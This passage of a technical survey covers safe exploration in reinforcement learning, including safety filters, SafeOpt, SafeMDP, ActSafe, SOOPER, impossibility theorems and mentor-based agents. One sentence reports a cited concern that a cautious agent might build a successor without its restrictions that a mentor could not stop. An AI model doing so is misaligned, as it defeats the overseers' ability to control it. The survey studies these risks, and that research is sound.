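When a filter changes an action, the learning algorithm must credit the reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. REINFORCE multiplies the reward by the score of the credited action, so the choice affects the gradient estimate. Suppose the ledge robot's mean steering angle is 7 degrees towards the drop, σ is 2 degrees, and the filter reduces every larger angle to 7. If every permitted angle earns a reward of 1, the true gradient is zero.

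If the algorithm uses the proposed angles, the scores above and below the mean cancel out and the estimate averages zero. If it uses the executed angles, the half of the draws that the filter reduced to 7 have a score of zero, while the other half have negative scores. The estimate then averages

−1 / (σ√(2π)) ≈ −0.2,

and the mean moves away from the drop for no reason. If every angle earned −1 instead, the same error would push the mean towards the drop. Gros and colleagues prove that with a random policy, the gradient is unbiased if the algorithm evaluates the score at the proposed action and uses the return that followed the executed one. In effect, the filter becomes part of the world in which the agent acts.

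Off-policy algorithms can train a critic Q(s, a) on the executed action, because the action's value doesn't depend on whether the policy or the filter chose it. Chen and Liu stored the filter's corrections separately as demonstrations and mixed them into TD3's training data. This agent reached the goal in 89.8 per cent of episodes, more than any other in their tests. But Krasowski and colleagues found that storing the executed action helped when the filter projected unsafe actions and did harm when it replaced them entirely. A replacement can be very different from anything the policy would have chosen, and at least one of their algorithms assumes that its data come from the current policy.

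DDPG and TD3 face another difficulty because they move the mean action along the critic's slope. Suppose the mean is 9 degrees and the filter reduces it to 7. A small change to the mean doesn't affect what the robot does, so the true gradient is zero. If the algorithm ignores the filter and uses the critic's slope at 7 degrees, it may push the mean to 10 or 11. Gros and colleagues derive a correction that removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the limit. The corrected gradient is unbiased, but it does not bring the mean back from 9 to 7.

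A safety filter can turn many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the rewards don't show which proposal was closest to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The paper compares two ways of training TD3 with a filter on four simulated tasks. Treating the filter as part of the environment usually worked better than treating it as the policy's last layer, and several runs with the latter method failed to converge. A perfect critic would be flat beyond the safety limit, but a learned critic has errors, and its slope may happen to point back towards safety.

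The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for the size of the correction,

w ‖a − a′‖²,

from the reward. At a mean of 9 degrees, the penalty restores a slope towards 7. It clearly improved results for A2C, an algorithm with a random policy, on tasks where a pendulum or a drone had to stay balanced, and where good performance and safety go together. In a navigation task whose best routes pass close to obstacles, it made A2C slightly worse. It also lowered the success rate of Chen and Liu's vehicle from 50.2 to 43.8 per cent. The penalty discourages the agent from testing the limit, which is a drawback if the best policy lies there.

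An agent that trains with a filter may depend on it and perform badly without it, so designers may have to keep the filter after training. Adding a filter only after training can also hurt performance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a policy for a small drone without a filter or any penalty for violations, then turned on a filter for a real flight. The drone followed its path poorly because the policy had never learned how the filter would respond. A policy trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path.

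## Directed exploration inside a set of policies or states known to be safe

Chen and Liu's experiments used separate components for the filter and the novelty bonus. The methods below base both protection and exploration on a single estimate of the agent's uncertainty. The estimate gives a range of plausible values for each relevant quantity, such as the grip of a patch of stone. The agent uses the pessimistic end of the range to decide what it may do and the optimistic end to decide what is worth investigating. If driving requires a grip of 0.4 and a patch's grip could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, the robot stays off the patch but has good reason to take measurements nearby.

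### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) developed this idea for problems without states. One application was spinal cord stimulation, where a physician looks for the electrical pattern that helps a patient most but must never apply a painful one. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, repeatedly picks a setting x and observes a noisy value of f(x). It must never pick a setting where f(x) is below a threshold h.

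SafeOpt estimates f with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model which assumes that similar settings have similar values. For every setting, tested or not, the model gives an estimate m(x) and a standard error e(x), which is small near tested settings and large far from them. The plausible range is

m(x) ± √β · e(x),

where β sets how cautious the range is. SafeOpt keeps only the overlap of all the ranges it has calculated for a setting so far, so a range can narrow but never widen. Call its lower end l(x) and its upper end u(x). In every round, the algorithm works out three sets:

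- The *safe set* grows by the rule given earlier: x joins if l(x′) − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ already in the set.
- The *expanders* are the safe settings that might enlarge the set. A setting x is an expander if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set, so that the best plausible result at x would certify something new.
- The *possible maximisers* are the safe settings whose upper end is at least as high as every lower end in the safe set.

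SafeOpt then tests the expander or possible maximiser with the widest range. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting within ε of the best one it could reach from its safe seed. A better setting may lie beyond an unsafe gap, where SafeOpt can't reach it. GP-UCB, an ordinary optimistic algorithm, doesn't have this limit, but it tested unsafe settings in their experiments.

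Later variants changed how the set grows. StageOpt, from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), expands the set for a fixed number of rounds, then looks for the best setting. The algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) tests random settings from the safe seed for a fixed number of rounds, then uses the results to certify a larger set. These tests are safe, but because they aren't directed toward expansion, many may fall where they cannot enlarge the set.

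### What one measurement certifies on a grid

SafeOpt can test any certified setting next, but a robot has to drive to each place it measures. SafeMDP, the algorithm introduced in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), therefore adds two requirements to safety. The agent must be able to reach a state from those already in the safe set, and it must be able to return to that set through certified states.

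Suppose the ledge opens onto a terrace, which the ledge robot divides into cells one metre wide. It can move up, down, left or right. Each cell has a grip between 0 and 1, the robot needs at least h = 0.4, and grip changes by at most L = 0.1 per step. The robot starts in the middle cell and measures a grip of 0.65, accurate to within 0.05. The grip there is at least 0.6, so a cell d steps away must have at least 0.6 − 0.1d:

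| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **0.4** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Row 2 | 0.3 | **0.4** | **0.5** | **0.4** | 0.3 |
| Row 3 | **0.4** | **0.5** | **0.6** | **0.5** | **0.4** |
| Row 4 | 0.3 | **0.4** | **0.5** | **0.4** | 0.3 |
| Row 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **0.4** | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A single measurement certifies the 13 cells in bold. Now suppose a low wall separates the top cell of column 3 from the cell below it. The robot could enter the top cell only from its neighbours in row 1, which it has not certified, so the top cell is safe but not reachable. Suppose also that the robot can roll down a kerb between columns 4 and 5 but not climb back up. The certified cell in column 5 is then safe and reachable, but the robot could not return from it. Excluding these two cells leaves 11. SafeMDP adds cells one step at a time, so it needs two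 rounds to include all 11.

The robot should next measure an expander, a cell whose measurement could enlarge the set. The grip in the middle cell is at most 0.7, so the cell at the left end of row 3 could have as much as 0.9. A lower bound of 0.7 there would certify every cell within three steps, but one of 0.45 would certify nothing new, since even a neighbouring cell might have only 0.35. SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest range and sends the robot there by the shortest certified path.

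The example also shows where expansion stops. The robot can certify a neighbouring cell only from a cell whose lower bound on grip is at least 0.5. Cells with a grip between 0.4 and 0.5 are safe to drive on, but the robot can't use them to certify their neighbours, so a ring of them would confine it permanently, however good the grip is outside the ring.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state, and that it certifies everything any algorithm could certify from the same seed with measurements accurate to within ε. The proof requires the agent to know exactly where each action leads, leaving only the safety of the states unknown. SafeMDP handles safety and returnability separately, which avoids the large optimisation problem that Moldovan and Abbeel's method had to solve at every step.

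SafeMDP was tested on a model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that a rover could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until it first attempted an unsafe move.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Most uncertain safe move, whether or not it can expand the set | Safe, but explored only a small part |
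| No check for a way back | Soon got stuck |
| No check for steep slopes | Crossed the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The second row is the most useful comparison because that method also used its uncertainty and stayed safe, and lacked only the test for whether a measurement could expand the set. However, the experiment used narrower ranges than the proof requires. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, a value meant to give safety in each round separately rather than over the whole run, and they had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration.

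Later work relaxed some of these restrictions. SNO-MDP, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), first explores to certify states as safe, then maximises a reward within them. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) deals with systems that have unknown, partly random dynamics. Its method estimates how likely each control is to keep the system safe and to leave it in a state from which an operator can reset it. It then tries the most uncertain control among those likely enough to do both.

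### Why seeking reward may not enlarge the set

An agent that only seeks reward can get stuck inside its safe set even if it is optimistic. Suppose the ledge has four lanes, and the robot has certified the two nearest the wall. Lane 1 earns a return of 10. Lane 2 runs through the worst of the rubble and earns between 5 and 7. Lane 4 is smooth and would earn 20, but the robot must measure the grip in lane 2 to certify lane 3, and the grip in lane 3 to certify lane 4.

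An optimistic agent chooses the permitted lane with the highest plausible return, which is lane 1 on every drive. Thompson sampling makes the same choice, because lane 2 returns at most 7 under every plausible hypothesis. Without the safety rule, an optimistic robot would go straight to lane 4, which might return 20. But the rule forbids lane 4, so that possible return doesn't affect which permitted lane looks best. The robot therefore never drives in lane 2 and never learns that lane 4 is safe.

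*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) makes this objection to optimism, Thompson sampling, and safe policy gradient methods such as LB-SGD, which follow the reward and so may never gather the data that would certify a better policy. Dithering would not reliably help, since small perturbations around lane 1 rarely take the robot into lane 2.

The problem would not arise if lane 2 earned more than lane 1, because an agent looking for reward would then measure the grip there anyway. But designers seldom know in advance whether an agent must try permitted behaviour that earns little in order to reach the best policy.

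### ActSafe: expand first, exploit afterwards

ActSafe applies the same idea to whole policies, which lets it handle continuous states and actions. It does not know the robot's dynamics, so it learns a model that predicts the next state and gives a measure of its own uncertainty, e(s, a). Many different dynamics are consistent with the data at any time. ActSafe permits a policy only if its expected cost would stay within budget under all of them. Training then proceeds as follows:

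1. The agent starts with at least one policy that the designers know to be safe.
2. Among the permitted policies, it finds the one with the largest expected total of e(s, a) over an episode. It calculates this total under whichever plausible dynamics make it largest.
3. It follows that policy for one episode and refits the model to all the data so far. As the uncertainty falls, the worst plausible cost of other policies falls too, and more of them become permitted.
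4. After a set number of episodes, it switches to maximising the reward, subject to the same safety test.

This is deep exploration because the total in step 2 covers a whole episode. On the four-lane ledge, the agent would drive through lane 2 because the grip there is uncertain, regardless of the reward there.

The guarantee assumes that the dynamics and the cost change smoothly, that random disturbances are Gaussian, and that a Gaussian process can represent the dynamics. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost then stays within budget in every episode, which meets the second of the four standards of safety. After enough expansion, the policy is also within ε of the best policy that a given number of expansion steps could have certified. The bound on the number of episodes is very loose and grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length.

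In their first tests of ActSafe, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole. ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the model's average prediction, ignoring its uncertainty, broke the safety limits, as did OPAX, which explores where its model is uncertain without any safety constraint. Because of its caution, ActSafe ended with lower rewards than either.

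Gaussian processes are too slow for tasks where the agent sees only camera images, so the practical version trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement as e(s, a). Instead of searching for the worst plausible dynamics, it adds a penalty of λe(s, a) to the cost, and As and colleagues chose λ by hand. On Safety Gym tasks, this version broke the constraints much less than CPO, LAMBDA and a third algorithm, though LAMBDA earned slightly more reward.

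Further experiments tested directed exploration separately. On three Safety Gym tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe did far better than a greedy version that pursued only the reward, and exceeded the cost limit only once. On a harder task, a cart had to swing up a pole without leaving the middle of its track, with rare rewards and a charge for large actions. As and colleagues compared four ways of collecting data:

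- Uniformly random actions, which were free to break the safety limit, did not produce a good enough model to solve the task.
- The greedy version did not find a useful policy either.
- An optimistic version, which added the uncertainty to the reward as a bonus, found a useful policy.
- ActSafe, which explored for uncertainty alone before it pursued the reward, found a better one.

The optimistic version's success shows that an uncertainty bonus can work alongside the reward, which is the approach SOOPER takes. The failure of random actions is direct evidence against undirected exploration on this task, although random actions are a cruder baseline than adding modest noise to a trained policy.

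On the same task, the safety constraint made exploration faster. ActSafe had learned enough after a million steps of exploration. OPAX, which had no safety constraint, needed 1.25 million, probably because it spent many steps in unsafe states that were irrelevant to the task.

### SOOPER: a cautious fallback and a single bonus

An agent that expands first earns little while it does so, and it may certify large regions that turn out not to matter for the task. SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, has no separate expansion phase. It requires a *prior policy*, a safe but mediocre policy from a simulator or from old data. At step t, the agent takes the action a that its new policy proposes only if

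cost so far + γ^t Q_c(s, a) < d.

Otherwise SOOPER takes the prior policy's action. Q_c(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking action a and then following the prior policy. To make the estimate pessimistic, SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost of each future step, proportional to the model's uncertainty.

Suppose the ledge robot has a budget of two steps in the strip and has already used one. Ignoring discounting, the model predicts a further 0.6 steps if the robot takes the proposed action and then drives cautiously. On familiar stone, uncertainty adds 0.3, which makes 1.9, so the robot may go ahead. On dusty stone, uncertainty adds 0.5, which makes 2.1, so the prior policy takes over. After more drives on dusty stone, the uncertainty falls and the robot may take the same action there.

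The new policy trains inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated drive ends as soon as the rule would call on the prior policy, and the agent receives a low estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can safely earn more without it. At each simulated step, the agent's reward is

r(s, a) + (k₁ + k₂) e(s, a),

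where k₁ is a weight for ordinary exploration and k₂ a weight for expansion. Since both multiply the same uncertainty, the agent in effect receives one bonus, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the total.

SOOPER's safety guarantee is similar to ActSafe's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. SOOPER also makes similar assumptions about smoothness and Gaussian disturbances, but it requires much more of its prior policy, which must incur no more cost from any state than the best safe policy would. The proof also requires the prior policy to be a Gaussian with some noise, so SOOPER does not eliminate dithering entirely.

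Wendl and colleagues also bound the regret over the whole of training, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the policy at the end. Over N episodes, the regret grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics and itself grows with N. The average regret per episode falls towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. That holds for very smooth dynamics but not for all the dynamics a Gaussian process can represent.

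SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks, using prior policies trained with slightly wrong dynamics. In all five, it kept its average cost within the limit throughout learning, and it matched or beat every other method that did so. The comparison included SAILR (which also has a fallback policy) and two standard CMDP methods, but not ActSafe, so the claim that one phase is better than two rests mainly on theory.

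The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car that took 60 actions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its motors and position measurements. Averaged over five runs, SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simple simulator, roughly doubled the reward, and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. In five more runs, the prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the limit.

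Other experiments changed one component at a time. On the cart task, regret was lowest with a moderate bonus. With a small bonus, the agent failed to expand its safe region, and with a large one, it kept exploring and collected less reward. When triggering the fallback no longer ended a simulated drive, the agent didn't learn to avoid triggering it, and costs stayed high. In a navigation task where the goal was smaller than in the prior policy's training, starting from that policy helped greatly, while agents that learned from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

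Wendl and colleagues list two open problems. SOOPER limits the expected cost of an episode but not the probability of entering a particular dangerous state, and it needs someone or something to reset the robot between episodes.

### CoLSafe-MDP: cheaper estimates

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. This matters for a rover with a small onboard computer. In September 2026, Murali and colleagues proposed CoLSafe-MDP, which keeps the structure of SafeMDP and SNO-MDP but replaces the Gaussian process with a local average. It estimates the safety of a cell as a weighted average of the measurements within a distance b.

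To calculate this average, the robot needs only two running totals for each cell, the sum of the weighted measurements and the sum of the weights. A third total gives the margin of error. A new measurement changes the totals only for cells within distance b, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of earlier measurements.

If all measurements within that distance count equally, the margin of error after n of them is

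L b + (v / n) √( 2(1 + n) ln(2M√(1 + n) / δ) ),

where v is the size of the measurement noise and M is the number of cells. The second term shrinks as data accumulate. The first doesn't, because neighbouring cells may differ from the one in question by up to L b. With the values from one of Murali and colleagues' experiments (L = 0.08, b = 1, v = 0.04, M = 400 and δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below 0.08. A cell's estimate must therefore exceed the threshold by about 0.16 before it can certify a neighbour, however much data the robot has.

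CoLSafe-MDP keeps a pessimistic set of cells certified as almost certainly safe and an optimistic set of cells that might be safe. Both sets take account of reachability and returnability. The robot first explores by driving to the most uncertain certified cell that is one move away from an uncertified cell in the optimistic set. When uncertainty is low enough throughout the certified set, it switches to maximising an optimistic estimate of the reward within that set.

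The safety guarantee limits the chance of entering any unsafe cell during the run, so it is stricter than those of ActSafe and SOOPER. But it applies only to a finite grid on which the robot knows where every move leads, and the designers must know L. The reward guarantee is weak because, with the values above and a discount of γ = 0.99, it allows the final policy to fall more than 16 points short of the best policy within the safe cells. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 100.

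Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP on randomly generated grids and on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. On the random grids, both methods found similar rewards without any violations. The results for Mars were further apart:

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe cells, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
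| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time for exploitation | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

Either the count in the first row or the description of the grid is wrong. A 40 by 40 grid has 1,600 cells, and about a sixth of these were unsafe, which leaves roughly 1,330 that any method could correctly certify. The claim that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many cells as SNO-MDP is therefore unreliable. The comparison also used a version of SNO-MDP that stops expanding the certified set once the best policy seems to lie inside it, so it was bound to certify fewer cells.

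The reduction in computing time is more credible, since it follows from how the two estimators work. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that CoLSafe-MDP expands more cautiously and needs more steps. That trade-off is good in a simulator, but on Mars, ten seconds of computing may well be preferable to the extra driving. They also leave larger and higher-dimensional problems to future work.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

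All these guarantees hold only if the true values lie within the plausible ranges. On the terrace, the robot assumed that grip changes by at most 0.1 per step. If it can really change by 0.2, a cell two steps from the middle might have a grip of only 0.2, and the robot would drive onto it after certifying it as safe. If the designers cautiously assume 0.3, the robot can't certify any neighbouring cell, so it never leaves the middle. Brogat-Motte and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their method, where overestimating the unknown bounds preserves safety but can slow exploration.

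Murali and colleagues consider L fairly intuitive to estimate from data. But those data come from ground the robot has already certified as safe, and gentle ground near the start is weak evidence that there is no sudden drop further on. Turchetta and colleagues note that if safety can change abruptly and the agent has no prior knowledge of it, no algorithm can guarantee that the agent visits only safe states.

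Using the same uncertainty estimate to judge safety and to direct exploration adds a weakness. Where the estimate is too low, the agent underestimates the danger and also gets little bonus for exploring. It won't go there to check, and if the task reward leads it there, the safety test may not stop it. An ensemble of neural networks can fail in this way if all its members make the same mistake, because they then disagree little.

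For the same reason, a newly initialised network cannot support a safety test. ActSafe's camera-based experiments began with 200,000 steps of data collection, out of five million, in which safety did not count. Its record of few violations covers only the steps after that. As and colleagues suggest collecting such data under supervision or in a simulator. They tested the simulator option by training an agent for 300,000 steps and then changing the motor strength and floor friction. Without the penalty for uncertainty, the agent did not always stay within the cost limit after the change.

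SOOPER kept costs within the limit in all five simulated tasks when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, in a form that the theory does not cover. The size of the uncertainty penalty mattered more. Larger penalties reliably kept costs within the limit, while smaller ones allowed higher rewards with less protection. The theory gives a formula for the penalty, but it depends on constants that nobody knows for a real robot.

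Experiments on hardware are also too few to confirm that the probability of failure is small. An algorithm that breaks its safety limit in one training run out of ten has a 59 per cent chance of completing five runs without a violation.

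## What no explorer can learn safely without prior knowledge or help

Even a correct estimate of uncertainty cannot protect an agent that has to try something to find out whether it is fatal. The deep-sea problem shows this if the bomb kills the diver permanently instead of deducting a point. The chest is still equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* does not include this version, so the comparison below is an illustration, not a published result.

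### The fatal chest

In a grid with N rows, an optimistic agent still opens the chest within about N dives, while an agent that moves at random needs 2^N on average. In half of the possible worlds the chest holds the bomb, so learning faster gets the optimistic agent killed sooner. In those worlds, at N = 50, the random agent would almost certainly survive any realistic training run.

Random moves are slow rather than safe, though. After M dives, the chance that the random diver has opened the chest is

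1 − (1 − 2^−N)^M.

With N = 10, that chance is about 5 per cent after 50 dives and 62 per cent after 1,000. Where the danger is only a step or two away, as on the ledge, random moves can reach it within seconds. The random diver avoids the bomb only because it explores poorly, which makes it equally bad at finding treasure.

A cleverer strategy can't avoid this trade-off. The agent sees the same things in both worlds until it opens the chest, so its probability p of ever opening it is the same in both. It dies with probability p if there is a bomb, and it misses the treasure with probability 1 − p if there isn't. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar puzzle, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which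 is which.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues more generally that no algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid traps in an arbitrary environment. A trap is a set of states that the agent cannot leave. Most algorithms with good regret guarantees assume that there are no traps, or that the agent starts afresh in every episode. Without either assumption, algorithms with a random exploration phase, such as ε-greedy, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

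### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

Regret counts every loss since the start, so an agent that makes one fatal mistake cannot keep its regret low. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to achieve even a much weaker goal, *asymptotic optimality*, will be destroyed or incapacitated.

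Their environments never reset and may depend on everything the agent has done so far. The only restriction is that a program could compute the probabilities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value V^π(h) is the discounted reward that policy π can expect after history h, scaled so that maximum reward forever has a value of 1. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

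V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1,

where h_t is the history before step t. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Given two slot machines, a strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better one approaches 1, while a weakly optimal agent may keep choosing the worse one as long as it does so more and more rarely.

Both definitions measure an agent's performance from its current situation onward. A dead diver meets them because no policy could earn more from that point. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps and even requires it to explore all of them in case they contain treasure.

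The theorem requires one assumption about the real environment, that the agent's value never approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues call this *No Heaven*. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time. Without this assumption, an agent might find a course of action that nothing could beat and stop exploring.

Suppose the ledge robot tries driving backwards near the edge a hundred times and then never again. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that the 101st attempt brings maximum reward forever. A program could compute this environment, so the definition of optimality covers it. Everything the robot has seen fits both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second, the gap between its value and the optimal value of 1 never closes. An asymptotically optimal robot must therefore make the 101st attempt,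 and by the same argument the 102nd. Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable plan, for any finite number of steps, infinitely often from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Some of those plans may be fatal. Suppose that in one recurring situation, a certain plan gives the agent at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself. Because the agent keeps trying the plan, its chance of surviving forever is zero unless such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that no longer has such opportunities *incapacitated*, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. They prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. A weakly optimal agent, also with probability 1, is either destroyed or ends up with such opportunities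 in only a vanishing share of time steps.

The theorem covers some sophisticated explorers, including a Thompson sampling agent and two agents, BayesExp and Inq, that seek out the most informative actions. It does not directly cover dithering, because ε-greedy exploration can miss features of an environment that appear more and more rarely, and so is not asymptotically optimal. But the same outcome follows more directly for an agent with a constant ε. With A actions to choose from, the agent carries out any plan of m steps with a probability of at least (ε/A)^m each time the situation recurs, so it also carries out the plan infinitely often. If ε instead falls as 1/t, the agent eventually stops making two random choices in a row.

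### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no timescale, so it doesn't rule out a long and useful life. "Incapacitated" also covers harmless cases. If the designers put a strong railing along the ledge, the robot can no longer fall, which satisfies the theorem without any damage. Cohen and colleagues compare good training conditions to parenting, in which a child may break an arm but not its neck.

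More importantly, an agent can give up asymptotic optimality. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would lead to flight, and never testing it. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected reward, can make the same kind of decision. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it never starts paying. With a discount of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Trying again is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent does better to stay with the safe action.

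An agent may stop exploring too late. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's initial beliefs may lead it to avoid traps or fall into them.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can choose actions on its behalf. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, so the probability of handing over control goes to zero. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor.

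Mentee's test environment was a 10 by 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. It earned more than the mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee can still go wrong when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

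Pessimism about anything new can close this gap. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids causing unprecedented events, up to a chosen level of complexity, with a probability as high as its designers like. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent is a simpler version. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. If it gives probability p to receiving −L forever, the value it expects is at most

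1 − (L + 1)p.

With L = 999, a p of just 0.2 per cent lowers this to −1, at which point the agent hands control to a mentor. A long record of good rewards keeps p tiny in familiar situations, but no such record exists when something happens for the first time. The agent also follows a mentor at random moments, less often over time, to learn from what the mentor does.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never triggers an event before a mentor has done so, provided that

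L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit therefore doubles the required L. The agent also matches or outperforms its best mentor at all but a vanishing share of steps, although the bound behind this result worsens with the square of L.

The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it would leave the chest shut unless a mentor had opened it. No computer can run the agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without its restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

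### Learning when to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid reasoning over all possible environments. In each of T rounds, their agent sees an input x_t, such as its position and speed, and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what to do. The payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all the rounds is the product

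μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T,

and the regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. A payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds gives an excellent average but a product of only 0.37. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to approach zero as T grows, whereas ordinary learning theory requires this only of the average. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

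To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent relies on *local generalisation*. If π_m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then

|μ_t(x, π_m(x)) − μ_t(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Advice for one spot on the ledge is therefore almost as good a centimetre away.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so it almost surely causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. In the proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, split into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, independently of the other sections, so the agent learns nothing about one section from the mentor's answer in another. The wrong action is harmless at the ends of a section, and its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle.

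Suppose T is a million, f is 10,000, L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. That makes about 450,000 rounds, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of getting through all of them is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor takes no risk.

The agent fails because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. It can succeed if the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. One sufficient condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, d, which means that a learner shown the right answer after every round can make at most d mistakes, whatever the inputs. The other is a finite *VC dimension*, a less demanding limit on how many patterns of actions the class can produce, together with inputs that are not too concentrated in small regions.

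Plaut and colleagues' algorithm limits the number of mistakes by giving each candidate policy a weight, querying the mentor at random times, and lowering the weights of policies that chose a different action from the mentor's. It limits the harm from each mistake by also querying the mentor whenever the proposed action is unfamiliar for the current input, meaning that the mentor has never shown that action for a similar input.

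Both the regret and the rate of asking then approach zero, but slowly if inputs have many dimensions. With n dimensions, the bound on the number of questions over T rounds grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is about 100,000 questions for n = 1 and 720,000 for n = 10.

### Rewards and lasting consequences

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and regret compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. The 2025 work by Plaut and colleagues adds rewards and lets actions permanently affect which states come later. There may be infinitely many states, and the agent never resets. Regret now compares two runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent loses almost the maximum reward at every later step.

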